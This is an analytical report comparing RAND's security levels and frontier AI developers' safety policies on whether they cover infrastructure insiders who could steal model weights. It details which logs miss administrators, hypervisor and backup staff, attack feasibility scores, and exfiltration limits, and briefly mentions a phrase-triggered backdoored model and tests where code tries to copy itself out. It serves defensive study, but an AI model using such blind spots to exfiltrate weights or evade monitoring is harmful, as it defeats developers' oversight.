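# Do AI Security Standards Cover Infrastructure Staff? RAND's Security Levels and Developers' Commitments Compared

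## Who are infrastructure-level insiders, and how can one tell whether a document covers them?

An infrastructure-level insider is a person with legitimate access to the systems beneath a software application: the host machine, the software that divides it into virtual machines, the firmware, the storage, the encryption keys or the building. The person can work for any employer, so the definition includes a cloud provider's engineer or a maintenance contractor as well as staff of the company whose application runs on the machine. AI developers worry mainly about such insiders reaching the weights of their most capable models. Someone who works below the application may be able to do so without going through the permissions and logs that apply to ordinary users.

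Much of the public advice on protecting weights comes from RAND, a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels (RAND, 2024). An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, and an SL5 system might stop the top operations of leading states. For each level, RAND gives a benchmark, which is its estimate of the minimum measures needed. It does not offer these benchmarks as a standard or a compliance test. Developers publish their own commitments in frontier safety policies, which state the safeguards a company will apply as its models become more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. The benchmarks and policies mostly use general terms such as "employees", "insiders" and "unauthorised access", so readers have to work out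 whether they cover, for example, a storage administrator at a cloud provider.

### Why a copy of the weights matters

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to reproduce such weights independently would also need the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. Using a finished copy is much cheaper. According to RAND, it requires knowledge of the architecture, which is the structure the designers fixed before training, and computing power, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who has the weights might be able to infer the architecture from them.

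Most of the developer's safeguards also don't apply to a stolen copy. Request filters, account bans and misuse monitoring work only within the developer's own service. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force trying to make SL5 achievable, pointed out in a talk, *Security*, that a thief can remove that training. The developer can't recall a copy once it is out. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

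Frontier models already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND reasons that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is most useful for catching people who normally move little data. Backup operators routinely handle terabytes, so volume alone is a poor sign that one of them is copying a model without authorisation.

### The layers and the people who work on them

The infrastructure a model runs on can be divided into six layers. Engineers would draw some of the boundaries differently, but each layer has its own staff and records.

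Who employs the infrastructure staff depends on where the model runs. A developer may own its data centre, rent machines in somebody else's, hand the model to a cloud provider that sells access to it, or let a customer run it on the customer's own premises. When a cloud provider sells access, the developer may employ none of the staff who run the machines. For example, Amazon Bedrock offers customers models from several companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs each company's models in dedicated deployment accounts, which the companies cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The people who look after those machines presumably all work for AWS or its contractors.

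The top layer contains the application's permissions and its query log. Researchers and product engineers, normally the developer's own employees, work at this layer, and customers use the model through it. The permission system determines who may send the model requests, fine-tune it or load its weights. The log records each request.

The operating system and the cluster, a group of machines administered as one, sit below the application. System administrators, platform engineers and site reliability engineers (the people who keep a service running) manage them. These staff work for the developer if it administers its own machines, and for the provider if the developer buys a managed service. An administrator of a host can generally read whatever the programs on that host can read, including the weights. Reading the weights this way involves no request to the model, so the query log does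 not record it. The operating system keeps its own log, but the same administrators may well control that too, unless the company sends a copy somewhere they cannot edit it.

In rented computing, the next layer is usually a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and controls them. The engineers who maintain it work for the cloud provider, and the developer may never know who they are, though a developer with its own data centre may employ them itself. They can control a virtual machine from outside, including its memory and disks, without involving the operating system inside it. A developer could therefore log everything within its virtual machines and still have no record of a hypervisor engineer's actions.

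Firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, runs before and beneath the operating system. Servers usually also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when its operating system is off. Firmware engineers work for hardware manufacturers and the larger cloud providers. The operations staff who use management controllers work for whoever runs the machines or for a support contractor. Operating system and hypervisor logs begin only when that software starts, so they don't record what happens earlier or what is done through the controller while the machine is otherwise off. RAND places firmware "somewhere on the boundary between hardware and software", so the hardware and software teams can easily each assume that the other is monitoring it.

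Storage, backups and encryption keys are beside this stack more than below it. Storage administrators, backup operators and key custodians may work for the developer, the provider or a specialist firm. The weights stay on their systems even when no model is running, possibly including copies the research team has forgotten. RAND warns that backups, leftover training checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during training) and a researcher's temporary copy may get less monitoring than the main copy. It cites Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment, where attackers accessed them. Reading a backup leaves no record in the logs of the live model or the machine that runs it.

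Encryption helps protect stored copies as long as the person who has the disks lacks the key. But RAND's experts said that some individuals in technical operations, legal departments or law enforcement have "break glass" access, an emergency authority that can extend to every relevant key. RAND was particularly concerned about these people because their access bypasses many other defences and some of their departments have little technical skill.

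The last layer is the building and its hardware. Data centre technicians install servers and replace failed parts, and guards, electricians, cooling engineers, cleaners and disposal firms also enter the building. Many of these people work for contractors, and some may work for a landlord who has no dealings with the AI developer. RAND notes that any service with access to the room can give an attacker a way in, even if its work is unrelated to the sensitive system, and that encryption alone does not protect data from an attacker with physical access. Software logs from the higher layers do not record who stood in front of a rack, so that information has to come from the door logs, visitor books and camera footage that the building's operator keeps.

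RAND's Appendix A collects real cases of this sort, and later reporting has changed the two best known:

- At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in 2004, attackers posed as overnight janitors in the version RAND took from an April 2005 press report, but The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009) established that the bank's own security supervisor had let two hackers in.
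- The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz with a mechanic, according to the 2019 account that RAND cites, and the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has since named him as Erik van Sabben, an engineer who installed equipment containing the malware in 2007, as Aksunger (2024), in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*, summarised its findings.
- At the US retailer Target, attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and then used that contractor's access to the Target network.

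In the corrected account of the Sumitomo case, the insider belonged to the security staff and was not a janitor, so the case is no longer a reason to check cleaners more closely. Somebody had turned down the sensitivity of the bank's cameras so that they did not record the trading floor. Police turned to building entry records and to footage from street cameras, which the bank did not control. The Register reported that the supervisor and both hackers later pleaded guilty. The Target case shows that a contractor's access can matter even when nobody at the contractor means any harm.

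### What a query log records, and what it cannot

When a customer types a question into an application that uses a model on Amazon Bedrock, the application sends the question to Bedrock together with its credentials. Bedrock checks that the credentials permit the call, and the call is logged at this point. According to Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the UK's environment department, the log entry includes the user's identity, the time, the internet address that the call came from and the details of the request. Keeping the text of questions and answers is optional.

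Bedrock then passes the question to machines that already hold the weights in memory, because loading them for every question would be far too slow. An operating system on these machines runs the program that does the arithmetic. Beneath the operating system are firmware and probably a hypervisor, and the hardware sits in a rack in a guarded building. The answer returns to the application, where the customer reads it.

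The entry is a good record of what the customer did, but it contains nothing about an administrator who logged in to the host that morning, an engineer who changed the hypervisor, an operator who copied the previous night's backup or a technician who swapped a drive, because none of them sent the model a request. The log still contains every query, so an auditor who checked only that log would find it in order.

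A cloud provider can log its own staff's actions separately from its customers'. In Google's cloud, the ordinary audit log covers the customer's people, and a second log, Access Transparency, covers Google personnel. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, entries in this second log include the affected resource, the action, the time and the reason, along with the Google employee's location, employing entity and job category. An AI developer that keeps its weights in a supported Google service could see at least some of what Google personnel do at the infrastructure level.

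The log has exceptions, though. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases in which the law forbids Google to notify the customer, and access that does not target customer data, such as a query for the average size of records across many customers. Under that wording, routine maintenance of the machines could well leave no entry. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists further scenarios in which Google does not log its personnel's access to customer data in Vertex AI Search, part of its AI platform. And since Google keeps the log about its own employees, customers largely have to trust that it is complete.

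AWS puts more weight on keeping its staff out. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" approach to Bedrock, with exceptions for particular models. *Data retention* describes one such exception. Some developers offer their models only if Amazon conducts human review, in which case AWS may retain a customer's inputs and outputs for its staff to read, but the developer does not see them. These provisions cover customers' data and do not specify who can access the developer's weights. Confidential computing tries to block administrators' access by processing data inside a hardware-protected area that is meant to be closed to them.

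### Four marks for reading a document

One way to compare documents is to search each one for wording relevant to the staff at each layer, then give each layer one of four marks.

- **Named**: the text identifies the layer or its staff. RAND's SL2 benchmark does this when it calls for training for employees who manage storage configuration and for site reliability engineers.
- **Implied**: general words would take in the layer on a natural reading, but the text does not mention it. The policy of the AI company Cohere, as METR quotes it, lists "insider threats" among the risks that its core controls address.
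- **Excluded**: the author states that certain people or threats fall outside the text. RAND notes that the threat model for SL2 does not include insider threats.
- **Silent**: no wording bears on the layer. METR found provisions on weight security in eleven of the twelve policies. The exception is the policy of Naver, a South Korean technology company, so on weight security every layer there is silent.

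RAND's SL2 has two marks in this list because its training measure treats storage staff as people who might misconfigure something by accident, while the note on its threat model excludes people who steal on purpose. A mark is therefore of little use without the measure and threat it refers to. Marks also record only a document's wording, not the quality of a control. A company may name a layer but protect it poorly, or protect it very well while describing it only in general terms.

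Asking whether RAND's "insider threat program" covers a storage administrator shows how the marking works in practice. RAND asks for such a programme at SL3, the first level meant to withstand insiders. Its main elements are background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights or to "any sensitive systems", training in how to report suspicious behaviour, and clear warnings about the consequences of a breach.

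If the developer employs her, the background check applies. The six-monthly screening also applies if the storage system counts as sensitive, as a system that holds the weights surely should. RAND's definition of sensitive interactions supports this reading, since it includes direct access to the weights and to any configuration files that affect the system's security. But the reader still has to infer that "sensitive systems" include storage. A company could list its training cluster and its code as sensitive systems, forget the backup store, and report in good faith that it has an insider threat programme.

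Now suppose she works for a cloud provider. RAND's text for the programme refers to "employees", and she is not the developer's employee, although a separate measure on suppliers may cover her. Reporting by colleagues also becomes less effective. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study in which people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of convicted employee exfiltration cases, but a developer's staff are unlikely to notice much about a technician on another company's night shift.

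A further reason to mark the phrase only as "implied" is that the elements RAND lists under this heading act on the person, through screening, training and deterrence. They do not limit what a storage administrator can copy or record what she copied. RAND has other measures for that, but the phrase alone does not include them. To be marked "named", a text would need wording such as "staff who administer storage and backups, including those of our cloud providers".

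Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as excerpted by METR, lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. This term is narrower than "insiders" because it may not include contractors. The policy also requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the security criteria in a "third-party partner's environment". That phrase refers to a place, and whether it also covers the people who work there is part of a dispute over whom the policy counts as an insider.

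### What follows from silence

A policy's silence is the hardest mark to interpret, because a company may have controls over its hypervisor engineers without mentioning them. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private. RAND grants that developers hold information which they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". Under its SL4 benchmark, developers should designate details of the weight security system as sensitive and use monitoring systems that most of their own employees cannot see. A developer that followed this advice closely might publish less about its security than a careless one.

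A control's absence from a developer's public policy can be weak evidence that the control is missing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 60 of 100 developers have a certain control over hypervisor staff, and 80 percent of those leave it out of their public policies. Of the 40 without the control, 95 percent don't mention it either, and the rest promise it for later. The control then goes unmentioned by 48 developers who have it and 38 who don't. A reader who finds no mention of it should lower the estimated chance that it exists from 60 percent to 48 out of 86, or about 56 percent. The omission would be strong evidence only if developers with the control nearly always announced it.

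Confidentiality is a better reason, however, for a policy to omit how a company guards against insiders than to omit which insiders the policy covers. An attacker would gain from knowing how a company configures its monitoring or which firm supplies its cameras. It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from reading that a company's threat model includes its cloud provider's technicians, and Anthropic's list of attackers in scope shows that a developer can publish such a statement. A developer whose policy doesn't say whom it covers may still have the control, since the people who drafted the policy may have written at a more general level.

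If a document doesn't mention infrastructure-level insiders, a customer or regulator who has only the public text cannot tell whether the controls on them are strong or missing. The company could also drop those controls next year without breaking a published promise. RAND saw a drawback in leaving security wholly to internal judgement, because when a theft could harm people far beyond the company, one security team's idiosyncratic view matters to all of them, and policymakers need enough shared understanding to question it.

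In the meantime, outsiders depend on informed guesses. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the leading developers' security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". She estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few very advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. If she was right, most had not yet completed SL3, the first level that RAND designed with insiders in mind.

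## What do RAND's five security levels ask of staff below the software?

RAND's levels are meant to withstand insiders only from SL3 upwards, so most of the measures that would restrain a system administrator or a data centre technician come at that level or above. These measures set rules for anyone with access to the weights, the machines or the room, and few mention such staff specifically.

### How RAND built the levels

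*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) bases RAND's levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The list has no category for people who run data centres or cloud platforms, although some of the industry experts may have done that work.

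The team compiled 38 attack vectors (distinct ways to get at the weights) from the interviews and published cases, and sorted them into nine categories. The great majority have real precedents. The team also accepted a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. It included some others, mostly specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge.

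The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each of RAND's five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The imagined victim is an average technology company with SL1 protections, and an attack counts as a success if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if other steps remain. These are the scores that bear most on infrastructure staff:

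| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Finding extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
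| Placing a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An OC3 attacker therefore has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with bribery and a 40 to 60 percent chance with direct physical access. Bribery here includes paying an employee who does not know what is going on. An attacker can hide their identity and, for example, present the money as payment for trying a new product.

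The scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and Nevo and colleagues describe the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. The experts varied widely in their views on physical access and on recruiting people, but broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

OC3 includes both criminal operations comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and lone insiders, who have far less money and skill but already have access. The OC3 score for each attack describes whichever of them is best at it, so the table doesn't show how likely a single backup operator is to succeed. The report's examples of OC3 insiders are disgruntled employees and a senior member of the research team, and it does not mention infrastructure staff among them.

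RAND also used the scores to assign measures to security levels. It started by placing each measure at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the attack that the measure is meant to stop. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Evading physical access controls and breaking hardware protection first score above 1 at OC4, so many of the physical and hardware measures start at SL4. The team then adjusted the lists with the experts, so the rule does not explain every placement.

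### The outcome and the list of measures

RAND defines each level by an outcome. An SL3 system, for example, "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". RAND's benchmark for that level is a list of measures. A company might achieve the outcome with somewhat different measures, or it might carry out the whole list and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy. A company that says it is "at SL3" could therefore mean either that it achieves the outcome or that it has carried out the measures.

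The difference matters for infrastructure staff because the definition has no exception for particular jobs. If a developer's own storage administrator could easily steal the weights, the system would not be at SL3, whether or not the benchmark mentions storage administrators. A cloud provider's engineer is a harder case, because the definition of OC3 refers to insiders "within the organization". RAND also limited itself to measures that AI developers can take themselves. It considered deployments in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, but wrote no separate benchmark for that organisation or for cloud providers.

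The interviewed experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels have nonetheless become a common vocabulary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) took the term SL5 from RAND, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems.

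### SL1 and SL2: outsiders and honest mistakes

At SL1, a developer relies heavily on its cloud provider, keeping the weights mainly in a standard provider's data centres, where the provider's guards protect them. An access log records which account opened the weights, or the storage unit that holds them, and when.

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model. Some SL2 measures still cover the lower layers. Production systems must receive security updates within 21 days, explicitly including updates to firmware and to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. These updates fix known flaws that an outsider could use, but the rule does not limit who may install firmware, and whoever applies the updates needs powerful access.

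At SL2, the developer lists the configuration errors that could expose the weights and trains storage managers and site reliability engineers on them.

RAND says more about storage. At SL2 the developer must keep the weights only on servers, encrypt them and hold the keys in a key management system. It must also either prevent unapproved copies or search its network for them regularly. Staff must record all sensitive interactions in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. RAND does not ask for hardware protection of that log until SL4, so at SL2 an administrator of the log server might still be able to change it.

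RAND asks developers to guard the data centre, admit only authorised people and keep a record of visitors. It says that storing the weights with a standard cloud provider meets the requirements for guards and controlled entry. The developer then doesn't need to find out who works in the building or which contractors enter it. But its security team must review every new vendor and supplier, so the provider should get some scrutiny as a company.

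### SL3: insiders enter the threat model

At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that an attacker may have unexpected access, for instance as an employee. The insider threat programme's screening and training begin at this level, but other SL3 measures do more to limit what staff can physically or technically do.

**Machines and buildings.** The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that it does not share with other organisations. The same applies to the devices that hold the encryption keys. Dedicated machines protect against attacks from other customers on the same hardware. LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024, let one program read what another had left in a graphics processor's memory, potentially including model weights. Dedicated machines give much less protection against the cloud provider's own engineers, who can still control them.

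Every route from a public area to the servers needs at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Guards search the premises frequently for intruders, for example every hour, and perhaps every month for unauthorised devices. The developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, must run these measures. RAND does not repeat its statement at SL2 that a standard cloud data centre is sufficient.

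**Access to the weights.** Even authorised users may not read a copy of the weights directly, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. RAND suggests three alternatives. Users can go through narrow services that the security team has certified, such as one that takes text in and sends text out. They can run any code they like on a server that releases only a small amount of output. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings), fit none of these alternatives.

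RAND applies this to "all interfaces to all copies". A root login, which gives an administrator full control of a host, is a way to reach a copy, so on a strict reading the developer would have to constrain it too. But RAND's examples are about researchers and engineers who use the model, and a company could apply the rule only to them and leave its administrators' access unchanged.

The limits on numbers are unclear in the same way. At most 100 people may have the output-limited access, 50 may use the isolated network and 20 may make copies of the weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has formally approved 12 researchers to make copies, and also has 25 administrators who can read the disks and 8 backup operators. The developer is within the limit of 20 if only the approved researchers count, but the total is 45 if everybody able to copy the weights counts. The stricter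 count seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but the benchmark does not settle which count applies.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule through a built-in override, through an existing vulnerability, or by opening the files directly instead of through the usual tools. Host and storage administrators can often open files directly, so this wording fits infrastructure staff better than most of SL3 does, but it concerns changes to code. For other sensitive actions, RAND asks that security staff review them first. Copying the full weights on purpose requires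 several people's approval each time, including a senior executive's. Read literally, that would apply to an administrator who backs up the weights or moves them to a new storage system.

Any supplier whose "employees, code, or services" could access sensitive materials must match the developer's own security. On a natural reading, this rule covers a cloud provider's hypervisor engineers, since they are employees of such a supplier. But it sets a standard for the company and does not require the developer to see how the provider screens individual engineers.

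SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. If a cloud host counts as such a service, this would rule out cloud hosting, yet the same benchmark recommends a dedicated cloud network such as AWS GovCloud over standard AWS. RAND more likely meant outside services to which a developer might give the weights. In that case, only the supplier rule would cover the cloud provider's staff.

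**Testing.** An outside red team, hired to attack the system as a real adversary would, receives employee credentials to test for insider threats. It also gets the system's design and code, and any other access it requests. RAND does not specify whose credentials the team should receive. A test that starts from a storage administrator's account can find very different weaknesses from one that starts from a researcher's, so a developer that wanted to assess the insider risk from its infrastructure staff would need to request a test that uses their credentials.

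SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. This could catch a common weakness, where the permission system and the encryption keys sit on the same host and its administrator may be able to defeat both. Staff also regularly compare the software that protects the weights with a read-only reference copy, which could expose a tampered hypervisor. A developer that rents its machines would need the provider's cooperation to check the hypervisor.

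### SL4: less trust in software and in pairs of people

SL4 is meant to withstand standard operations by leading state-backed groups. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware where security is critical, so several measures stop depending on the machine's administrators to behave well.

The developer keeps the weights in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from everything else. It may be one device or a whole data centre. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the requirements, though a more specialised service might. Any cloud arrangement would need at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. Third parties may never access the weights or the protected setup. This would seem to stop a manufacturer's engineer from repairing a server there, although RAND does not discuss repairs.

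RAND asks for the monitoring logs to be protected in hardware, for example by a one-way link to a separate network, so that an administrator of the monitored machine can send entries but not change them afterwards. It also asks for confidential computing "when available", with the key to the weights generated and kept inside the protected area and only audited code allowed to run there. RAND noted in mid-2024 that GPU versions of confidential computing did not yet protect against physical attack.

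All hardware must undergo a source code audit, which in practice has to include firmware, though the measure doesn't mention it. RAND identified network cards and GPUs as particularly large gaps. A change to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait, for at least 24 hours in RAND's example, so that someone who takes over several employees' devices cannot propose and approve it overnight.

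Rules on entry become much stricter. Neither one person nor two people acting together can physically reach the protected setup without further approval or validation, so two technicians who had agreed to steal a drive would still need to get past somebody else. Guards and electronic systems watch every route, and the developer records every entry. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick into or near the setup.

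The insider threat programme now has two tiers. The first covers employees with access to the company's internal network or code, which would include most of the developer's own infrastructure staff. It is modelled on US government policy for staff who handle classified data. The second, stricter tier covers people with direct access to the weights and is modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, the US scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons. It involves some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. Whether an administrator belongs in this tier again depends on whether being able to read a disk counts as direct access.

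SL4 testing also starts from a position closer to that of an infrastructure insider. In one test, the developer places software inside the protected setup, where it repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. In another, a team starts at the server that stores the weights and looks for ways to get information out.

### What the output limits would allow for a one-terabyte model

SL3 and SL4 both limit how much data can leave. In RAND's SL3 example, a server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a hypothetical 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model. RAND's example of an overall ceiling is 1 percent of the weights a year at SL3, or 10 gigabytes for this model, and 5 percent at SL4, or 50 gigabytes.

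A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker will compress each weight to 4 bits, and it warns that even a quarter of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed version is 250 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is 62.5 gigabytes. The table shows how long the theft would take if the thief used the entire allowance.

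| Limit | Output in a year | Full 1 TB copy | Compressed copy, 250 GB | Quarter of compressed copy, 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 example server, 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |
| SL3 example ceiling, 1% a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |
| SL4 example ceiling, 5% a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

Fifteen months is not much protection for a model that stays valuable for longer. For such a model, RAND sets the limit as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. In this example, the SL3 ceiling would drop to 1 gigabyte a year and the SL4 ceiling to 5. The example server, at 400 kilobytes an hour, would then exceed the SL3 ceiling, and the developer would have to slow it to about 114 kilobytes an hour.

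Another of RAND's examples fits the ceiling even less well. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of, say, 50 accounts. One researcher could take out 12 gigabytes a year, which already exceeds the 10-gigabyte ceiling, and 50 could take out 600 gigabytes. A developer would have to treat the overall ceiling as binding and give each researcher a much smaller share.

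The SL4 percentage is higher than the SL3 one, but the SL4 limit is a much stronger measure against infrastructure staff. The SL3 limit applies only to certain interfaces, mainly the servers on which researchers run their own code. A storage administrator who sends a backup over a different connection doesn't use those interfaces, so the limit doesn't slow her down. The SL4 limit covers every network connection out of the protected setup, and the hardware enforces it, for instance through cables that cannot carry data faster than the limit allows. An administrator's permissions can't speed up a cable, so she would have to replace it or carry out a disk, which the SL4 rules on entry are meant to prevent.

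At six bytes per word, however, 50 gigabytes a year lets the protected setup send out only about 260 words a second in total. A popular chatbot would need far more, so its developer would have to run many separate setups or accept a higher limit. The experts debated output limits heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

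### SL5: nobody works alone

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 benchmark contains the report's broadest rule on people, which bars anyone, including authorised personnel, from interacting with the system unless other trusted and authorised people are present. This rule covers administrators and technicians without naming them, as long as "the system" means the machines as well as the model.

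If someone loses the password or security key, the data are permanently lost, because RAND allows no other way to retrieve them. This removes the "break glass" access that worried RAND's experts, so no staff are needed to hold it. However, the developer must accept the risk that a mistake could permanently destroy a copy of the weights.

Staff must also put security above keeping the service running. They may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault, even while the system is down. This rule would affect infrastructure staff most, since they are under pressure during an outage. It is needed because, according to RAND's account of attack methods, an attacker could disrupt an important service on purpose, expecting engineers to bypass the defences in their hurry to repair it.

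The weights stay either on a completely isolated network or in a special device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. For a one-terabyte model, each device used to carry data out could hold at most 10 gigabytes. Staff inspect the equipment often, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. This is one of the few measures that would reveal a technician's tampering after it happened.

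### What a search of the full text finds

The word "hypervisor" does not appear in RAND's report. "Firmware" appears in the benchmarks only in the rules on security updates, which require critical updates to production systems within 21 days at SL2 and seven days at SL3. It also appears in the appendix on attack methods, for example in a passage on firmware flaws that endangered millions of data centre servers and came to light through a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte.

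The word "administrator" appears only in that appendix, where RAND uses an administrator opening another user's account as an example of an access route that companies may neglect to secure. None of the benchmarks mention management controllers, although the appendix cites a flaw in AMT, a remote management feature built into some Intel chips.

The word "storage" appears throughout by comparison, and all five benchmarks have a heading for how to store the weights. Nearly all of this text covers places, devices and encryption. The benchmarks mention the people who manage storage once, in the SL2 training measure. Backups of the weights have no measure of their own either, so they come under the general rules on copies.

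### The layers against the levels

The table gives one mark to each layer and another to the people who work on it, as possible thieves. Staff are "excluded" throughout SL1 and SL2 because OC1 and OC2 attackers by definition have no existing access to the organisation. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, so a layer that RAND names at SL2 remains named at higher levels. At SL3 and above, most infrastructure staff are "implied" because the supplier rule and the limits on access cover them in general terms. The only people RAND directly mentions as needing limits on their access to the weights are the researchers and engineers who use the model. The hypervisor is "implied" from SL2 because the rule on updates applies to all software. In the firmware row, "named" refers only to firmware, since management controllers are at most implied.

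| Layer | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application permissions and query log | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff named | Layer named; staff named | Layer named; staff named |
| Operating system and cluster | Layer implied; staff excluded | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied |
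| Hypervisor | Layer silent; staff excluded | Layer implied; staff excluded | Layer implied; staff implied | Layer implied; staff implied | Layer implied; staff implied |
| Firmware and management controllers | Layer implied; staff excluded | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied |
| Storage, backups and keys | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied |
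| Building and hardware | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff excluded | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied | Layer named; staff implied |

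## What do RAND's levels leave out, and what has later work added?

All five of RAND's levels describe protection only against someone stealing, copying or imitating a model's weights. They don't cover an insider who damages the model, or who uses it secretly and takes nothing. Two documents from 2026 go further. A draft standard for SL5 includes sabotage, and a RAND report covers protecting the know-how behind AI models.

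### Tampering and secret use

RAND focused on weights partly because a stolen copy is so useful, and partly because weights are easier to protect than the rest of an AI system. Many staff need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers. By contrast, most people who use the weights never need to read the whole file.

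RAND acknowledges that a developer must also protect a model's integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it running), and must guard against misuse of legitimate access. It leaves out all three to keep the subject manageable. It also omits training data poisoning, because that is less likely to be part of a theft.

RAND chose its measures to prevent theft. It counts tampering only where it helps a thief, for instance when someone manipulates a model that screens network traffic for attacks. If a storage administrator replaced the weights with a version that writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request, the output limits at SL3 and SL4 wouldn't stop her, because no data would leave the building. Some other measures might help, such as regularly comparing software with a reference copy.

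The levels cover secret use slightly better. A cluster administrator might secretly run the model on the company's own machines, without its usual filters, and keep only the answers, without copying the model. Under one SL3 measure, developers should avoid interactions with the model that bypass monitoring or constraints, which would seem to rule this out. But that measure is one of the rules on how authorised users access the weights, and it is unclear whether those rules bind administrators.

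### Executives who approve the access

A company's executives can have its model weights copied without needing to steal them. One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly cooperate, perhaps because someone has paid the company. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet use with the courts' permission. In a related attack, an investor uses its influence to promote a partnership that gives another institution access.

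An administrator who copies the weights to a partner's server on an executive's orders may think she is just doing her job. At SL3, deliberate copying needs several approvals, including a senior executive's, but this is a weak safeguard if that executive wants the copy and the other approvers work for him. SL4 adds vetting of investors and others in positions of influence, a security team with the authority to refuse compromises on security, and a measure on reporting suspected illegitimate incidents. Reporting helps against executives only if staff can report to someone the executives don't control, such as a body outside the company.

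### Criminals and insiders in one class

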